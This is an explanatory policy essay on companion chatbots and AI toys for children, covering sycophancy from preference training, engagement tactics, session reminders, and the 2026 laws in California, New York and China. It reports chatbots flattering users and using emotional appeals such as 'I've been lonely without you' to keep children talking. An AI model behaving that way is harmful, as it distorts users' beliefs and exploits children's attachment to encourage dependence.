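Language models tend to flatter users because of how companies train them. People compare possible replies, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. De Freitas and colleagues cite research connecting this process with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and echo their beliefs. Sycophantic replies make users more satisfied at first but may leave them with less accurate beliefs.

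Flattery could also encourage dependence, particularly in adolescents. If fifteen-year-old Nadia tells the AI detective that her friends are selfish, and it agrees every time, she will see less and less point in ringing them. But children can recognise flattery as insincere, like the boy who called his toy fake after it flattered him.

Apps can prompt a child to come back after they have left, for example with a notification during dinner that a detective character has found a clue. They can also reward the child for returning, and unpredictable rewards are especially hard to ignore. If a character only occasionally has a new outfit, the child has to open the app to find out. An earlier version of California's SB 243, as summarised by BillTrack50, would have required companies to prevent unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive engagement.

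The wording of a prompt probably matters a good deal. "Your next five sums are ready" gives a child a reason to come back, and if she is young, the message could go to a parent, who can judge whether it is a good time. "I've been lonely without you" makes the child responsible for the character and has no obvious use except to bring her back.

### Session limits, reminders and referral

Television used to limit sessions without anyone having to design a limit. When an episode of *Dora the Explorer* ended, a child who wanted more had to wait or ask. A conversation with a language model has no natural ending, so a designer who wants one has to create it. The gentlest way is probably for the character to finish a story and say goodnight. If a timer cuts the character off mid-sentence, the child may cry, which the limit was supposed to prevent.

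Short sessions don't necessarily reduce learning much, since the Dora games were also brief. Their effect on dependence is harder to predict, because limits reduce hours of use but not necessarily a child's need for the character. A one-hour limit would interrupt Nadia the novelist but would not affect the Nadia who needs ten minutes with the detective to fall asleep.

California's SB 243 requires a reminder instead of a limit. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a notice at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. The notice must suggest a break and state that the chatbot is not human, according to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*.

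Experiments with children have tested something related, but far more frequent. In the Dutch study of the robot Nao, an adult interrupted 14 times in about 12 minutes. One notice every three hours will probably change children's beliefs much less. A child who talks to a toy for 15 minutes at bedtime will never see the notice, and a five-year-old couldn't read it.

Many adolescents already know what the notice would tell them, and some become attached anyway. For them, the suggestion to take a break may be the more useful part of the message, although it is easy to dismiss.

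Referral to an adult could do more, because it gives the child somebody else to talk to. SB 243 requires companies to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. This is sensible, but most sadness is less extreme. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) mentions a study by the research organisation RAND in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. For most of them, a suggestion to talk to a parent, a friend or a school counsellor would fit better than a hotline number. A six-year-old needs simpler wording, such as "Let's go and tell Dad."

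Suggesting that the child talk to an adult, rather than reporting her, also leaves her in control of her secret. This fails if the adult is the problem, so a good referral would offer more than one person. To judge whether referrals work, someone has to check what happens next. From July 2027, companies in California must report how many crisis referrals they have issued, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. That figure won't measure whether anybody got help.

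### The rules in December 2026

Most of the new rules come from California, New York and China. They restrict particular features, particular products or whole kinds of relationship.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Break and AI reminders for known minors; crisis referral |
| California SB 1119 | Signed September 2026 | Yearly child-safety assessments and independent audits |
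| California SB 867 | Signed 10 September 2026; ends 1 January 2031 | Bans toys that include companion chatbots |
| New York S.9051-B | Signed 28 October 2026; starts 1 January 2027 | Declared emotions, relationship claims, flattery, memory and other features for minors |
| New York S.9408A | Signed 24 November 2026; starts 22 February 2027 | Bans toys with AI chatbots for five years |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | In force since 15 July 2026 | Ban virtual companions and partners for minors; measures against addiction |
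| Character.AI's own restriction | In effect since November 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s |

California began with a cautious law, SB 243. James Steyer, who heads Common Sense Media, called it a "Nothing Burger" after what he described as pressure from the technology industry, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill that year, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that might foreseeably encourage self-harm, for example.

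In September 2026, California enacted a much tougher set of laws, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). The audits required by SB 1119 could in principle cover farewells and flattery as well as dangerous content. However, the audit reports will be confidential (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), so parents may not be able to compare chatbots.

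New York's law on chatbots is the most detailed. The text, New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies to any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language, apart from narrow tools such as customer service bots. That seems to include general assistants, where a good deal of friend-like use happens. With a minor, such a system may not:

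- suggest that it is a human or living character, or that it has human emotions
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user
- offer personal opinions, emotional appeals or flattery
- ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings
- use personal information that the user shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from suitable adults

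The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Companies also can't rely only on users' claims to be adults, which removes the easiest way to avoid SB 243's protection for "known" minors. The drawback is that many adults will have to prove their age too.

China's approach depends more on the role the software plays. Singer and Sheehan (2026), who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describe draft rules from December 2025 aimed at addiction and other psychological harms. The final rules, which CGTN (2026) reported in April, prohibit services from offering virtual companions or romantic partners to minors. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the rules exempt various services, including work assistants. It also reports that the European Union's AI Act was due to require chatbots, from 2 August 2026, to disclose that they are not human.

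The US federal government has done less. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry in September 2025 into several AI companies and the risks their chatbots pose to children. A year later, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had harmed children.

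### What would change for a child

These rules would affect Nadia's detective differently. In California he could stay sarcastic, with a notice every three hours. New York's rules would ban him, because the first one on the list prohibits a chatbot from playing a human character for a known minor. She could still ask an assistant there to help her write about a detective, as long as it didn't pretend to be him. China's rules would probably bar him as a virtual friend, but not as a chemistry teacher. On Character.AI, she can no longer talk to him unless she signed up with a false age.

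This is a large change to teenage role-play, and it affects the young novelists on Discord as well as the Reddit users who can't stop. New York's rule is simple to understand, but it treats a dragon in an adventure the same way as a boyfriend character who needs constant reassurance.

The six-year-old with the plush rocket would lose less under New York's rule, which would stop the toy from asking on Tuesday about the tooth she lost on Monday. In experiments, a robot's memory seemed to help children aged about 8 to 12 stay close to it, but the experiments did not measure dependence. The rule therefore removes a feature that probably strengthens the bond, without good evidence that a stronger bond is harmful. It also helps protect privacy, because a company has less reason to keep information it can't use.

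Experiments have also tested chatbots that talk affectionately or confide feelings, with mixed effects on closeness. None measured the effects of a child using such a chatbot every night, which is the main subject of the law.

New York's ban on emotional appeals may not cover every way a character can delay a goodbye. It should cover "Please don't leave, I need you!", which is also the kind of line that turns customers against a company. It is much less clear that the ban covers "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which contains no obvious emotion and kept adults talking longest. The attorney general can extend the ban to other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. A simpler rule would require the character to say goodbye when the child does.

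The vague wording could also lead companies to restrict their toys too much. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, so it is hard to say "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". "Good try!" could count as encouragement or as flattery. The toy that charmed children by saying its favourite number was seven was technically offering a personal opinion. A company worried about breaking the rules might make its toys give stiff, rule-quoting replies like the one Gabbo gave the five-year-old who said she loved it.

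The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* raises a different objection to an earlier draft, arguing that students from poorer families, who use AI tools in place of private tutors, would suffer most if companies withdrew or restricted them. The law doesn't require companies to withdraw AI tutors, and a tutor can explain fractions without claiming to be a friend. The objection is stronger when applied to memory, because the tutor would have to identify a child's trouble with fractions again every day if that trouble counts as a matter "personal to the user".

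### The case for and against banning chatbot toys

California and New York regulate toys more strictly than chatbots. California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), forbids making or selling any toy for children under 16 that includes a companion chatbot. It defines such a chatbot as one that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. The bill passed the state Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1, according to the office of its author, Senator Steve Padilla. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026) reports that violations of the state's ban can cost up to $15,000 a day.

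Ted Lempert, president of Children Now, which sponsored the California bill, argues that it gives the state time to get safety standards right before the toys reach children. This argument is stronger for toys than for most products because the makers can't know in advance what a toy will say, and the youngest users can't judge what it says and often play with it out of their parents' hearing. Children would also miss few proven benefits during the wait, since the best evidence that characters help children learn doesn't come from chatbot toys, and families can watch Elinor's prewritten episodes without a chatbot toy.

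Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, has wider objections. In OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), its programme director Rachel Franz warned that AI toys can create false trust and friendship and reduce the time children spend with people. There is little evidence on lost time. Fairplay's privacy concern is easier to support because it does not depend on how strong the bond becomes. Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) points out that children often confide in their favourite toys, and a connected toy can pass what they say to its maker and other companies.

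The main argument against a ban is that it is too broad. Reason Foundation told legislators in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that the bill would deny children technologies that might benefit them and would discourage innovation and investment. The California Retailers Association also opposed the bill. The benefit to children is uncertain, but a shy child or one with a speech difficulty could plausibly gain from a patient toy, and a ban would apply to good and bad toys alike.

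Makers have some room to adapt. GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026) distinguishes a conversational companion from a bear that plays a recorded story when someone squeezes its paw. A toy that answers questions about dinosaurs and forgets the child afterwards might also fall outside California's definition, because it may not sustain a relationship. This exemption would push makers towards the kind of character with the best evidence that children learn from it and the least risk of encouraging dependence.

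A toy ban is also easy to get around. A five-year-old in Los Angeles won't be able to get a new talking rocket, but her parents can open a chatbot on a tablet and put it beside an old toy rocket. SB 243 would then entitle her to a notice, which she is too young to read. Toys may deserve stricter rules because small children take them to bed, but the tablet runs much the same software.

Families can keep the toys they already own, since the bans apply to making and selling them. But a small company that can no longer sell in either state may shut down its servers, which would stop its toys from talking. Some children would then lose a character as abruptly as Moxie's owners did. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring companies to give several months' notice and to let families save what they can.

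The bans are meant to allow time to write standards, but they could also make those standards harder to write. California's text has no exception for research. On a plain reading, a university there could not build a prototype toy with a companion chatbot and send it home with twenty families, even to study whether it should be sold. An exemption for supervised studies would fix this, ideally with the results made public before the ban ends in 2031.
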